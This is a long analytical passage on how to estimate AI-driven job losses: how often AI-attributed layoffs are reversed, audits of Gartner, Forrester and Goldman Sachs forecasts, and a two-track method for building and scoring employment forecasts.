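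Suppose that ten firms each cut 100 posts because of AI. One later refills 60 posts, another 30, a third 6 and a fourth 4, and the other six refill none. Of the 100 refilled posts, 30 go to people who held them before. Then 40% of the firms have rehired somebody, 20% have refilled at least a quarter of their posts, 10% of the posts have come back, and 3% of the dismissed workers have returned. Only the 10% is a reversal rate that a forecaster can apply to a number of job cuts.

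### Predictions from Gartner and Forrester

Articles often list these surveys beside predictions from two research firms as though the predictions were also observations. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027, half of the companies that had attributed headcount reductions to AI would rehire staff to do similar work under different job titles. The prediction concerned customer service. The same announcement also reported that only 20% of 321 surveyed customer service leaders had reduced the number of agents because of AI, but this finding got less attention.

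In October, Gartner predicted that by 2029, employers would rehire 30% of the employees they had dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. The title of its press release makes this conditional on organisations not overhauling their workforce planning, and the release then describes Gartner's new framework for that overhaul. Gartner analyst Tori Paulman has put the figure for large enterprises closer to 40%, according to SmarterArticles.

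Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, and Careerminds gives the date as 2027. HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* describes Forrester's conclusion as similar to Gartner's February prediction, but Gartner's is about half of the companies rather than half of the layoffs. If half of the companies each refilled a tenth of the posts they had cut, Gartner would be right, but only 5% of the posts would have come back.

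The headline of TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* presents Forrester's expectation as something already happening. The article also credits Forrester with finding that 55% of employers regret laying workers off for AI. Forrester was probably citing Orgvue's 2025 survey, which found the same percentage, but only among leaders who had made such redundancies. Readers who see the number under both names could easily mistake it for two independent findings.

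The two firms also disagree about pay. Gartner expects rehiring to cost more, and Forrester expects the jobs to return offshore or at much lower wages. Both could happen, for instance if employers pay extra to rehire a few specialists and send routine work abroad, but none of the surveys above covered returning workers' pay.

Neither firm has published a count of refilled posts that would support these forecasts. The forecasts may turn out to be right, but averaging them with the surveys would treat analysts' expectations as observed data.

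### A range for the reversal rate

Payroll-type records give the best baseline because they don't depend on anyone's memory or motives. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that Visier, a workplace data platform, analyzed data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the employer that had dismissed them. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent rise that Visier could not explain.

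Visier counted layoffs for any reason, and most of the period it studied came before generative AI. It also counted only people who returned, whereas a reversal can mean hiring someone new for the post. If half of refilled posts go to former staff, a return rate of 5.3% implies that firms refill 10.6% of the posts they cut. If a third do, it implies about 16%. Nobody has measured the share that goes to former staff after AI cuts, and the calculation assumes that employers treat AI layoffs like any others.

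The employer surveys give a second route. If firms make cuts of similar size,

*reversal rate = share of firms that refill any posts × average share of posts those firms refill*

Orgvue and Robert Half both put the share of firms that rehired after AI job cuts at about 32%. In Careerminds' survey, firms that had refilled at least a quarter of the posts they cut had refilled about 57% on average, using the midpoint of each band. Multiplying the two gives a reversal rate of about 18%. This is probably too high, because the 57% leaves out firms that refilled less than a quarter of their posts. If the average share refilled were 25%, the reversal rate would be 8%. Even if every firm that rehired anyone had refilled every post, the rate would be only 32%.

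A defensible range for the share of AI-attributed layoffs up to late 2026 that are reversed is therefore about 5% to 30%, with 15% as a reasonable single estimate. The lower end is close to Visier's rate for layoffs in general. The upper end is close to the ceiling from Orgvue and Robert Half and a little above the lowest reading of Careerminds' answers. For every 100,000 such layoffs, the single estimate would mean 15,000 refilled posts and the range would mean 5,000 to 30,000. Forrester's prediction would mean 50,000.

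The range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. The two routes give overlapping estimates, but each depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Three of the four surveys behind the range come from firms that sell staffing-related advice or services. Better evidence could change the estimate substantially.

For an individual firm, a forecaster who knows the tests should use them instead. If a firm cuts in line with the share of work its managers expect AI to do, *p*, and AI actually does a share *d*, the firm will need to refill

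*reversal rate = (p − d) / p = 1 − d/p*

For the call centre this is 43%. It is zero for a firm that cut jobs only after its own tests, because *p* then equals *d*. In Careerminds' survey, 53.8% of respondents said that a clearer understanding of what AI can do would have led to better decisions.

This formula should not be used to work out *d* from the reversal rate. A reversal rate of 15% does not show that *d* is 85% of *p*, or that managers were only slightly too optimistic, because firms may leave posts empty even when AI cannot do the work. A firm that cut posts because sales were falling has no work for new hires, even if it blamed AI and its AI system does nothing. Other firms put up with worse service. In Careerminds' survey, only 21.4% said that AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, which means that many firms had problems they had not solved by rehiring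 everyone. A low reversal rate is therefore evidence that the jobs have gone, but only weak evidence that AI is doing the work.

### Why fewer jobs come back than the mistakes would suggest

Companies may reverse job cuts by hiring offshore. Suppose the call centre is in Ohio and refills its 30 posts by hiring 10 agents there and 20 in the Philippines. It has reversed 43% of its cuts, but Ohio has regained only 14% of the lost jobs. A forecast of US employment should use the smaller figure. If Forrester is right about where the jobs will go, even a high reversal rate would do little for the workers who lost their jobs.

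An analyst who searches job adverts for the old title will miss reversals in which the firm rehires under a new one. A better test is whether the new staff do the old work. People who answer the calls that AI cannot resolve are refilling the jobs of customer service agents. An engineer who maintains the AI system is doing new work, even if the firm pays for the post with money it saved on agents. Checking AI's answers is partly old work and partly new. Such jobs may be common, since more than half of Careerminds' respondents complained that AI had needed more human oversight than they expected.

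Fewer job cuts are reversed when AI improves before firms can rehire. If the call centre could rehire instantly, it would need 30 agents back. If recruitment takes a year and the system goes from resolving 40% of calls to 50% in that time, the firm needs 50 agents in all and refills only 20 posts, so the reversal rate falls from 43% to 29%. Some managers will expect this and tolerate poor service until the AI improves instead of recruiting. Since AI has improved quickly over the past year, reversal rates measured on cuts made in 2024 and 2025 may overstate the rate for cuts made now.

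The true reversal rate for recent cuts could still rise. About two thirds of the AI-attributed cuts since 2023 date from 2026, and the firms that announced them have had little time to change their minds. Careerminds' respondents mostly refilled posts within six months, which suggests that the rise will not continue for years, but firms whose plans run to 2030 cannot refill posts until they have cut them.

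The largest gap concerns hires that firms never make. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected about two thirds of AI's effect on employment to come through reduced hiring. If a company cuts 90 posts by dismissing 30 people and leaving 60 vacancies empty, then refills 5 of the 30, a survey about layoffs would put its reversal rate at 17%. If it fills none of the vacancies, the rate over all 90 lost posts is under 6%. If it later fills 10 of the 60, that rate rises to 17%, but those 10 hires look like ordinary recruitment because none of them brings back a former employee.

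The range of 5% to 30% therefore applies to layoffs. Extending it to all displacement assumes that firms lift hiring freezes as often as they refill jobs they cut, and no survey has tested that. Firms could lift freezes more often, because doing so is cheaper and less embarrassing than recalling staff, or less often, because no dismissed employee, union or angry customer reminds managers of an unfilled vacancy. Until somebody measures this, a forecaster should apply the reversal rate to layoffs and state a separate assumption for the missing hires.

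## Finding what a published forecast is built on

Gartner and Forrester published their rehiring predictions without a count of refilled posts behind them, and many forecasts of job loss reveal just as little about their basis. To trace a forecast, find the document where the number first appeared and write the calculation as a multiplication. For one occupation it looks roughly like this:

*jobs lost = workers × share of their work AI can do × share of that work firms give to AI × pass-through*

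Suppose an occupation has a million workers, AI can do 65% of their work, firms give AI 20% of that work, and half of the saved hours lead to fewer employees. The loss is 65,000 jobs. A forecaster who multiplies only the first two terms gets 650,000, because leaving a term out has the same effect as setting it to 100%. This calculation ignores any new demand that lower prices bring. The wording of a forecast often shows which term its author started from.

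| Input | Wording to look for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rated exposure | "Exposed", "at risk", "could be automated" | Whether firms use AI for the work, and whether they then need fewer people |
| Demonstrated performance | "Current use cases", or a named test | How much AI improves after the test |
| Employers' intentions | "Plan to", "expect to" | Whether the plans happen |
| Developers' predictions | "Could", "within five years" | The evidence and the probability |
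| Expert judgement | "The median respondent" | Why the experts think so |
| A model that assumes capability | "Scenario", "under our baseline" | How likely the assumption is |

### Rated exposure

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, is the best-known exposure forecast. It put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and an algorithm extended those labels to 702 occupations. Rating whole occupations pushed the figure up. A 2016 paper for the OECD instead used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and put 9% of US jobs at high risk.

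Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, so they were not offering their 47% as a forecast of job loss. Read as one, it failed badly, since US employment has risen from about 144 million in 2013 to about 160 million.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) produced the exposure scores that most later studies use. They estimated that language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half of the tasks in 1.8% of jobs. The share rose 25-fold, to just over 46%, solely because they also counted software that they assumed developers were likely to build around the models.

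Scores of this kind have had some success at predicting where change would appear, since the shortfall in young workers' employment is in the more exposed occupations, but they have not predicted how large the change would be. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives one reason. A firm that adopts AI may reorganise its work so that some tasks disappear without AI doing them. If a call centre's customers start logging in through an app, its agents no longer need to check who is calling, and a score for that task gives no information about their jobs.

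### Demonstrated performance

Few forecasts of job loss start from what AI has already done at work. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) includes one as a secondary figure. It estimates that 2.5% of US jobs would be at risk if firms across the economy used AI as its early users did and cut staff in proportion to the time saved. Assuming that firms turn all the time saved into staff cuts raises the estimate, while assuming no improvement in AI after August 2025 lowers it. The document's main estimate, 6% to 7%, depends on an assumed future gain in productivity.

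Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made a shorter-range forecast in July 2026, based on 18 months of research into how people use Claude. He wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI. His main reason, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, is that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any job on the Labor Department's list. Unemployment fell from 4.2% in June to 4.0% in November, but the forecast runs to July 2027. Its weak point is that it relies on records of past use, which reflect the models customers had then.

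Employers' intentions, such as finance chiefs' forecast of 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, are closer to actual decisions to cut jobs, but so far employers have planned more cuts than they have made.

### Developers' predictions

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who also worked for Google at the time, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. He was extrapolating from progress in image recognition and left out the rest of the job, such as advising other doctors, performing procedures and taking responsibility for a diagnosis.

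Radiologist employment rose instead. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year. By then Goldman Sachs listed radiologists among the workers least at risk from AI. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so hospitals that had followed his advice would have run short of new radiologists from about 2021.

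Amodei's warning is more recent and broader. In May 2025, he warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and leave 10% to 20% of the workforce unemployed (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He based this on his own expectations of how quickly AI would improve and how quickly firms would move from using it as an aid to letting it do the work.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis several times. In a January 2026 essay he described AI as a general substitute for human labour. In May, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that making something more efficient can increase its total use. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might still cause great disruption. In June he suggested that lasting job loss might be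 inherent in the technology.

The one-to-five-year window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. News reports such as *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still repeat the warning. Counting five years from the latest article moves the deadline to late 2031, so a forecaster should keep the original date.

With unemployment at 4.0%, reaching 10% by May 2030 would take about 10 million more unemployed people, or roughly 240,000 a month. Current data show no sign of this, but the rate rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years around the 2008 financial crisis. The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to check because no official series counts them. The nearest evidence is the 19% shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, which is in the direction Amodei described but far smaller than half. Because he said "could"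 and gave no probability, even 4% unemployment in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

### Expert judgement

The newest large survey of experts on AI and employment is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale and Stanford. The survey covered academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and the share of adults in the labour force to fall only slightly, about as much as an ageing population would explain.

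They also asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, a scenario the economists gave a 14% chance. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that in this scenario the economists expected unemployment to be 6% in 2030, up from about 4%, and the labour force to shrink from 62.6% of adults to 59%, and to 55% by 2050.

The 6% is lower than Amodei's 10% to 20%, but it leaves out people who stop looking for work. In this scenario, about 55.5% of adults would have a job in 2030, compared with 60.1% now. If everyone who left the labour force counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 11%. Some of them would have retired anyway, so the effect of AI lies between the two rates.

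The 10 million in HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* is AI's share of the workforce decline by 2050 in the rapid scenario alone. Weighted by its 14% chance, that scenario adds 1.4 million job losses to an overall forecast. The experts were also very unsure about the scenario, and their 10th-percentile forecast for 2050 puts fewer than 45% of adults in the labour force.

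It is too early to score these forecasts. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so better capability tests would settle only part of their disagreement. They answered before the large gains on the Remote Labor Index in 2026, so the 14% may already be out of date.

### Models that assume capability

Some models take AI's ability to do the work as given and calculate the consequences. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, the simulated labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs, each AI worker has a fixed capability score and applies to several firms at once. A person finds roughly one opening at a time. A firm replaces a person with a capable AI worker when the wage saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of dismissal:

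*(w − c) × 12 > F*

Here *w* is the human wage, *c* is the cost of the AI worker and *F* is the cost of dismissing the human worker. With *w* = 1 and *F* = 2, an AI worker that costs 0.7 saves 3.6, which is more than *F*, so the firm dismisses the human worker. At a cost of 0.9 the saving is 1.2, which is less than *F*, so the firm keeps them. If *F* rises to 8, the firm keeps them in both cases.

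| Cost of AI as a share of the human wage | Dismissals per run | Positions at the firms | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22 | 312 | 4.1 points |
| 0.8 | 22 | 297 | 7.0 points |
| 0.9 | 0 | 290 | 7.5 points |
| 1.0 | 0 | 277 | 9.2 points |

Unemployment rises most when AI is as expensive as people and firms dismiss nobody. Cheap AI lets firms expand, and some of the new positions go to people. Expensive AI leaves firms small, but it still fills many vacancies because it applies for so many. The result also depends on how customers respond to lower prices. AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.5%, but almost nothing when the same cut raises sales by 8%.

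These numbers describe a simulated market, not the United States. That market has about 28% unemployment before any AI arrives, its wages never change, and the paper describes its parameters as stylised. The model is useful as a warning that a forecaster who counts only layoffs, or who assumes that cheaper AI always leads to more job losses, could be wrong even about whether employment rises or falls.

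The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), starts from tasks instead of job applications. He took the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which covered about 19.9% of the economy's work by value, and assumed that automating 23% of it would pay within ten years. On that work he assumed average cost savings of 14.4%:

*productivity gain = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66% over ten years*

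The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology, and the savings come from early trials of AI assistants. If all the exposed work were worth automating, the gain would be 2.9%. The formula does not estimate unemployment. Acemoglu was giving his own judgement rather than a result of the model when he said on a Goldman Sachs podcast in 2026 that he expected net job losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years, or at most 3 to 6 million jobs.

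Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, feed different assumptions into a single task-based model. In their modest scenario, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so calm labour data in 2026 are consistent with all of them.

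### Common faults

Readers often mistake exposure for job loss. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) repeated the bank's estimate that 300 million jobs worldwide are exposed to AI automation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs Is Saying 300m Jobs Will Be Lost to AI* (2025) had already presented the same number as losses. The sign of this mistake in a forecast is a missing term for adoption or pass-through.

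Another fault is extrapolating from one month of layoff announcements. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman counted about 1,200 AI-attributed layoffs in October. Challenger's count for November was nearly 21,000, so a forecast based on either month alone would be misleading. Phrases such as "at this pace" suggest this fault.

Announcements also mislead when people convert them into other quantities. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) multiplies AI-attributed cuts by salaries and states that it ignores re-employment. Someone on $90,000 who finds a similar job after three months loses $22,500, a quarter of a year's pay. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 construction jobs from building data centres. Subtracting gives a net gain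 of 111,000 jobs, but that figure omits the hires firms never made, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

An old test score is a poor upper limit on what AI will be able to do. A forecast made in late 2025 that assumed AI could complete at most 2.5% of freelance projects during 2026 would have been too low by a factor of 16, because Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. A forecast has this problem if it cites a score without its date, or looks years ahead and holds the score constant.

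Finally, the forecaster may be selling AI or promoting a remedy for its effects. Amodei's warning advertises how capable his company's AI is, and Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) proposes what governments should do about the effects. But we can't tell from this incentive alone whether he is right. McCrory works for the same company and reached a much less alarming conclusion, and Amodei himself suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue, which would cost Anthropic money. It makes sense to consider which way the incentive could bias the forecast, then look for a forecast of the same quantity from somebody without that incentive.

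### An audit of Goldman Sachs' 9%

Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers, about 15 million people, over roughly ten years. His forecast is a good one to audit because he has published most of its parts.

| Line of the forecast | What it rests on | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 25% of US work hours | Rated exposure | Does not measure AI's results in firms |
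| Full adoption raises productivity by 15% | An assumption about capability and adoption | Unchanged since at least August 2025 |
| Each 1% of productivity displaces 0.5% to 0.6% of workers | The record of earlier technologies | Gives 7.5% to 9%, so the headline uses the top of the range |
| 15 million workers | 9% of the labour force | About 14.4 million if taken from people with jobs |
| Over ten years | An assumption about the speed of adoption | Has no start date |
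| Unemployment rises by less than one point | Losses spread evenly, and most people find work within a year | Conflicts with Goldman's own research on recessions |

The forecast depends mostly on the 15% gain. The January estimate of 6% to 7% was based on the same figure (Fortune, 2026). It also matches the 1.5 points of yearly productivity growth that, according to Korinek and colleagues, Goldman economists projected in 2023. The best AI systems have changed greatly since then. If the gain were 25%, the same ratio would give a displacement of up to 15%.

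PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports that Goldman changed its method. Its economists used to estimate the number of people unemployed at a given time, and now estimate the flow of people out of their jobs, including many who soon find another. The increase from 6–7% to 9% therefore isn't evidence that AI has become more capable.

The wording also became harsher. On the podcast, Briggs spoke of workers "reallocated to new positions". By October his note called them displaced, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In the PYMNTS headline, AI eliminates the jobs. Briggs expects new jobs to absorb these workers, so he is not forecasting 15 million fewer jobs in the economy.

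The forecast also leaves out employers' beliefs. Its ratio comes from technologies that had already raised productivity, so it cannot capture firms that cut staff before AI works, or the jobs they later refill. Spread evenly over ten years, 15 million people is 125,000 a month. Briggs estimates that AI currently reduces job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month. The two figures measure different things, but the forecast clearly requires AI's effect on jobs to accelerate sharply.

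The unemployment estimate is the weakest part of the forecast. If 0.9% of workers lose their jobs each year and each takes six months to find another, AI adds about 0.45 points to unemployment at any time. But in the October note, Briggs found that firms automate routine jobs mostly during recessions. If half of the ten-year job losses fell in a single recession year, AI would add 2.25 points by the same arithmetic, on top of the recession's own effect, and people would probably take longer than six months to find work. In its outlook for 2027, Goldman forecasts no recession and expects the larger effects of AI only in later years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

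## Building and scoring the forecast

The main gaps in Goldman's 9% estimate are that it has no start date and leaves out what employers believe. A forecaster can avoid them by running two calculations for the same workers over the same dates. The *belief track* starts from the cuts that employers plan and estimates how many will last. The *performance track* starts from the work that AI does to a stated standard and estimates how many fewer people employers will need.

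### The belief track

*lasting cuts = P × r × [s + (1 − s)(1 − q)]*

Employers plan to cut *P* jobs because of AI and go on to cut *P* × *r* of them, where *r* is the realisation ratio. A share *s* of the cuts made is based on measured performance, and the formula assumes that all of these last. The rest are based on expected performance, and *q* is the chance that an employer refills one of those posts.

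If *P* is the 501,836 fewer jobs that finance executives expected in 2026 and *r* is 14/32, from McKinsey's surveys, employers make about 219,600 cuts. If *s* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5, the bracketed term is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so about 132,000 of those cuts last.

| Chance that an unproven cut is reversed (*q*) | Share of all cuts that last | Lasting cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 184,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 132,000 |
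| 0.7 | 0.44 | 97,000 |

The values of *P* and *r* come from surveys, while those of *s* and *q* are illustrative. The responses of Davenport and Srinivasan's executives imply an *s* of about 0.15 at most, though this counts firms rather than jobs. A *q* of 0.5 means that employers reverse 40% of all cuts, above the 5% to 30% that the evidence on reversals supports. The single estimate of 15% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.19, so the figure of 184,000 fits current evidence best.

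Neither survey figure exactly fits the formula. The 501,836 is a net change, in which growth at some firms offsets cuts at others. McKinsey's figures for increases in employment give a ratio of 8/13, or 0.62. If the firms that expected to shrink planned 700,000 cuts and the rest planned 198,000 extra jobs, applying the ratio for decreases to the cuts and 0.62 to the extra jobs would give 306,000 cuts and 122,000 extra jobs. The net loss would then be 184,000 instead of 219,600, before any reversals.

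The ratio *r* also overlaps with *q*. McKinsey asked about the change in headcount over a whole year, so a firm that cut a post in September and refilled it in March probably did not report it as a loss. Using a high *q* as well would subtract some reversals twice.

The executives were also forecasting a sharp break from 2025, which is a reason to keep *r* well below 1. Baslandze and colleagues report that AI had changed employment by an average of −0.01% in 2025, at small and large firms alike, while executives at the large firms expected a fall of 0.7% in 2026.

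The forecast of 132,000 is close to the 142,393 cuts that US employers blamed on AI from January to November 2026, and a *q* of 0.44 would reproduce the employers' figure almost exactly. That match would be weak evidence for the forecast, because the forecast counts lasting losses and the employers' figure counts announced cuts. Choosing *q* after seeing the data could also produce any total between 97,000 and 184,000. A better test would set all four inputs before the data arrive and compare the result with lasting losses.

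### The performance track

*jobs lost = workers × share of hours AI does to standard × share of employers using it so × pass-through*

For an invented occupation with a million workers:

*1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 30,000*

The 0.3 should be the share of hours AI saves after subtracting the time people spend checking its work. If AI can do tasks that took 40% of hours, and checking takes a quarter of the time those tasks took, the share is 30%. The 0.25 should be the share of the occupation's workers whose employers have AI doing the work to the same standard. A firm that has bought licences but still has staff redo the results counts as zero.

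These inputs are high compared with measured use of AI. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.25 implies that AI has taken over 7.5% of the occupation's hours. Meng and Chen cite surveys in which American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saved 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. The example therefore assumes that AI saves at least three times as much time in this occupation as the national average.

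The 0.4 for pass-through is at the high end of what evidence from the first years of chatbots supports. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to Danish administrative records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and workers reported benefits, but two years after ChatGPT's launch the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2%. Meng and Chen divided the largest job loss among young workers that the Danish results could not rule out by the time saved. They got 0.34 to 0.36, or up to 0.43 under a different assumption about how many workers used AI. Those results predate agents that complete whole tasks, so pass-through could now be higher.

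Pass-through depends mainly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI cuts the hours needed for each unit of output by 10%, labour is the only cost, and the firm passes the whole saving on in lower prices. If sales then rise by 5%, the firm needs 0.9 × 1.05 = 94.5% of its former hours. That is a loss of 5.5%, so pass-through is 5.5/10 = 0.55. If sales rise by 10%, the firm needs 99% of its former hours and pass-through is 0.1. How firms choose among applicants may matter much less. In the simulated market of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, screening changed who got hired but not how many people AI displaced.

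A forecaster should show the result for several pass-through values. In the invented occupation, a pass-through of 0.1 gives 7,500 lost jobs and a pass-through of 1 gives 75,000. Nationally, savings of 1.4% to 2.2% of hours across 160 million workers equal 2.2 to 3.5 million full-time jobs, so each 0.1 of pass-through adds roughly 220,000 to 350,000 lost jobs. Those savings have built up since 2022, so the resulting job losses can't be compared with a belief-track figure for 2026 alone.

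### Why the tracks must not be added

Both tracks estimate the same lasting losses. In the original call-centre example, managers plan 70 cuts and make all of them, and the firm later refills 30 of the jobs. None of the cuts is based on a test. The belief track gives 70 × 1 × (1 − 30/70) = 40 lost jobs, and the performance track gives 100 × 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 40. Adding the two results would count each lost job twice, for a total of 80.

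The difference between the tracks is more useful than their sum. If the performance track is higher, either employers have not yet noticed what AI can do and more cuts are likely, or the assumed pass-through is too high. If the belief track is higher, either reversals are likely or some of the cuts had other causes.

The belief track deserves more weight in a one-year forecast, because headcount twelve months from now depends largely on budgets and hiring plans that managers have already made. A five-year forecast should rely more on the performance track, because by then firms that cut too deeply will have had time to rehire, and firms that underestimated AI will have had time to catch up or lose business to others. Employers' five-year expectations are also weak evidence, since the only realisation ratio so far covers one year.

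If the belief track gives 12,000 lost jobs in the invented occupation next year and the performance track gives 30,000, weights of 0.75 on belief and 0.25 on performance produce a forecast of 16,500. A five-year forecast needs projected inputs, since keeping today's 0.3 would repeat the mistake of treating an old test score as a limit. If AI does 60% of the hours to standard in five years and half of employers use it that way, the performance track gives 120,000. If the belief track gives 40,000, weights of 0.2 on belief and 0.8 on performance produce 104,000. These weights are judgements, because nobody has yet scored enough job-loss forecasts to estimate them.

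An outside forecast can serve as a check on the longer horizon. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines probability forecasts from several dozen people on each question. On December 5, 2026, the median forecast for total US employment, compared with 2025, was no change in 2027, a fall of 0.9% by 2030 and a fall of 2.2% by 2035. On a separate question, which assumes that AI stops improving on benchmarks, the median was a rise of 0.9% by 2030. The gap of 1.8 percentage points, or about 2.9 million jobs, is only a rough measure of the effect these forecasters expect from further AI progress by 2030, since different people answered the two questions and AI at its current level would still displace some workers. The forecasters were also very uncertain. The middle half of the combined forecast for 2030 runs from a fall of 6.2% to a rise of 3.2%.

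### When a premature cut sticks

In the belief track, *q* is fixed, but a firm that has cut a job too early can either rehire now or leave the post empty until AI can do the work.

Suppose an empty post saves the firm $5,000 a month in wages and costs it $8,000 a month in undone work, a net loss of $3,000. Rehiring costs $15,000 once, for recruitment and training. If AI later becomes good enough, the firm will cut the post again, which costs another $6,000. Rehiring therefore costs $21,000 in all, and waiting costs $3,000 a month, so the firm should wait if

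*months until AI can do the work < (15,000 + 6,000) / (8,000 − 5,000) = 7*

These figures are invented, but the rule holds for other figures. If the undone work costs less than the wage, the firm never refills the post, whatever AI can do. If staff have not left yet, rehiring costs almost nothing and the limit falls to two months. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its 45 job cuts while the staff were still employed, as the rule suggests. If AI improves steadily and the net loss shrinks from $3,000 a month to nothing by the time it is ready, waiting costs half as much and the limit rises to 14 months.

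Faster progress therefore means fewer reversals. Suppose 100 firms make the same mistake, and their waits for a good enough system are spread evenly between 0 and 24 months. About 29 leave the posts empty and 71 rehire, so *q* is 0.71. If AI improves twice as fast, the waits run from 0 to 12 months, about 58 firms leave the posts empty, and *q* falls to 0.42, even though the managers are no better informed.

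The rule depends on when managers *expect* AI to be ready. A manager who always believes that the right system is six months away will always wait rather than rehire. After a year, the firm has lost $36,000 to avoid a cost of $21,000. Overoptimistic managers therefore cut too early and rehire too late, so a low reversal rate can reflect the same false belief that caused the cuts.

Rehiring can also depend on what other firms do. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model local services such as law offices and design studios. A firm with a full team of specialists keeps more of each dollar of sales, because it can charge more and spends relatively less on AI. But it has to pay the team even when business is slow. Rebuilding a team pays only if

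*extra margin per dollar × sales > payroll of the rebuilt team*

If a team adds 20 cents of margin per dollar of sales and its payroll is $1 million, rebuilding it is profitable only when sales exceed $5 million. Suppose each firm sells $5.5 million when every firm in a city has a team, because staff spend their wages locally, and $4.5 million when all the firms have cut their teams. In the second case, no firm gains by rebuilding alone, although all would earn more if they rebuilt together. Banerjee and Wang find that firms starting from the same workforce may rebuild if they expect demand to grow and stay automated if they expect it to shrink.

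This result is theoretical, and it would matter little to a call centre whose clients are elsewhere. Where it does apply, reversals would come in clusters, so a forecaster who treated each firm's decision as independent would make the forecast range too narrow.

Fast progress can also delay the adoption of AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait, where a system installed today captures only a share of later improvements. Suppose a firm that waits has a 90% chance of finding deployment worthwhile later, and that running a system now would make the firm 20% better at using AI. If today's system captures half of future improvements, faster progress adds 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 units to the value of deploying now for every 0.9 it adds to the value of waiting, so waiting gains more. If the system captures 80%, deploying now gains more, by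 0.96 to 0.9. Firms that rent AI by subscription are probably closer to the 80% case, because they can switch models easily. Firms that build a system around one model may hold back, which would keep the share of employers in the performance track low for longer than we would expect from test scores. Tewari's model leaves out competitors, who might not wait.

### Gradual and sudden replacement

The performance track multiplies averages, so a small rise in capability always produces a small rise in job losses. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. It separates an AI system's competence (how well it does tasks) from its coordination (how well its copies work together as a firm adds more of them).

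In their example a small economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, and a copy of the AI costs as much as the lowest wage that people will accept. In one version the AI works inside firms alongside people. Its coordination stays fixed at 0.96, and its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. The number of coders and writers in the firm falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero, which it reaches at a skill of about 3.30. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

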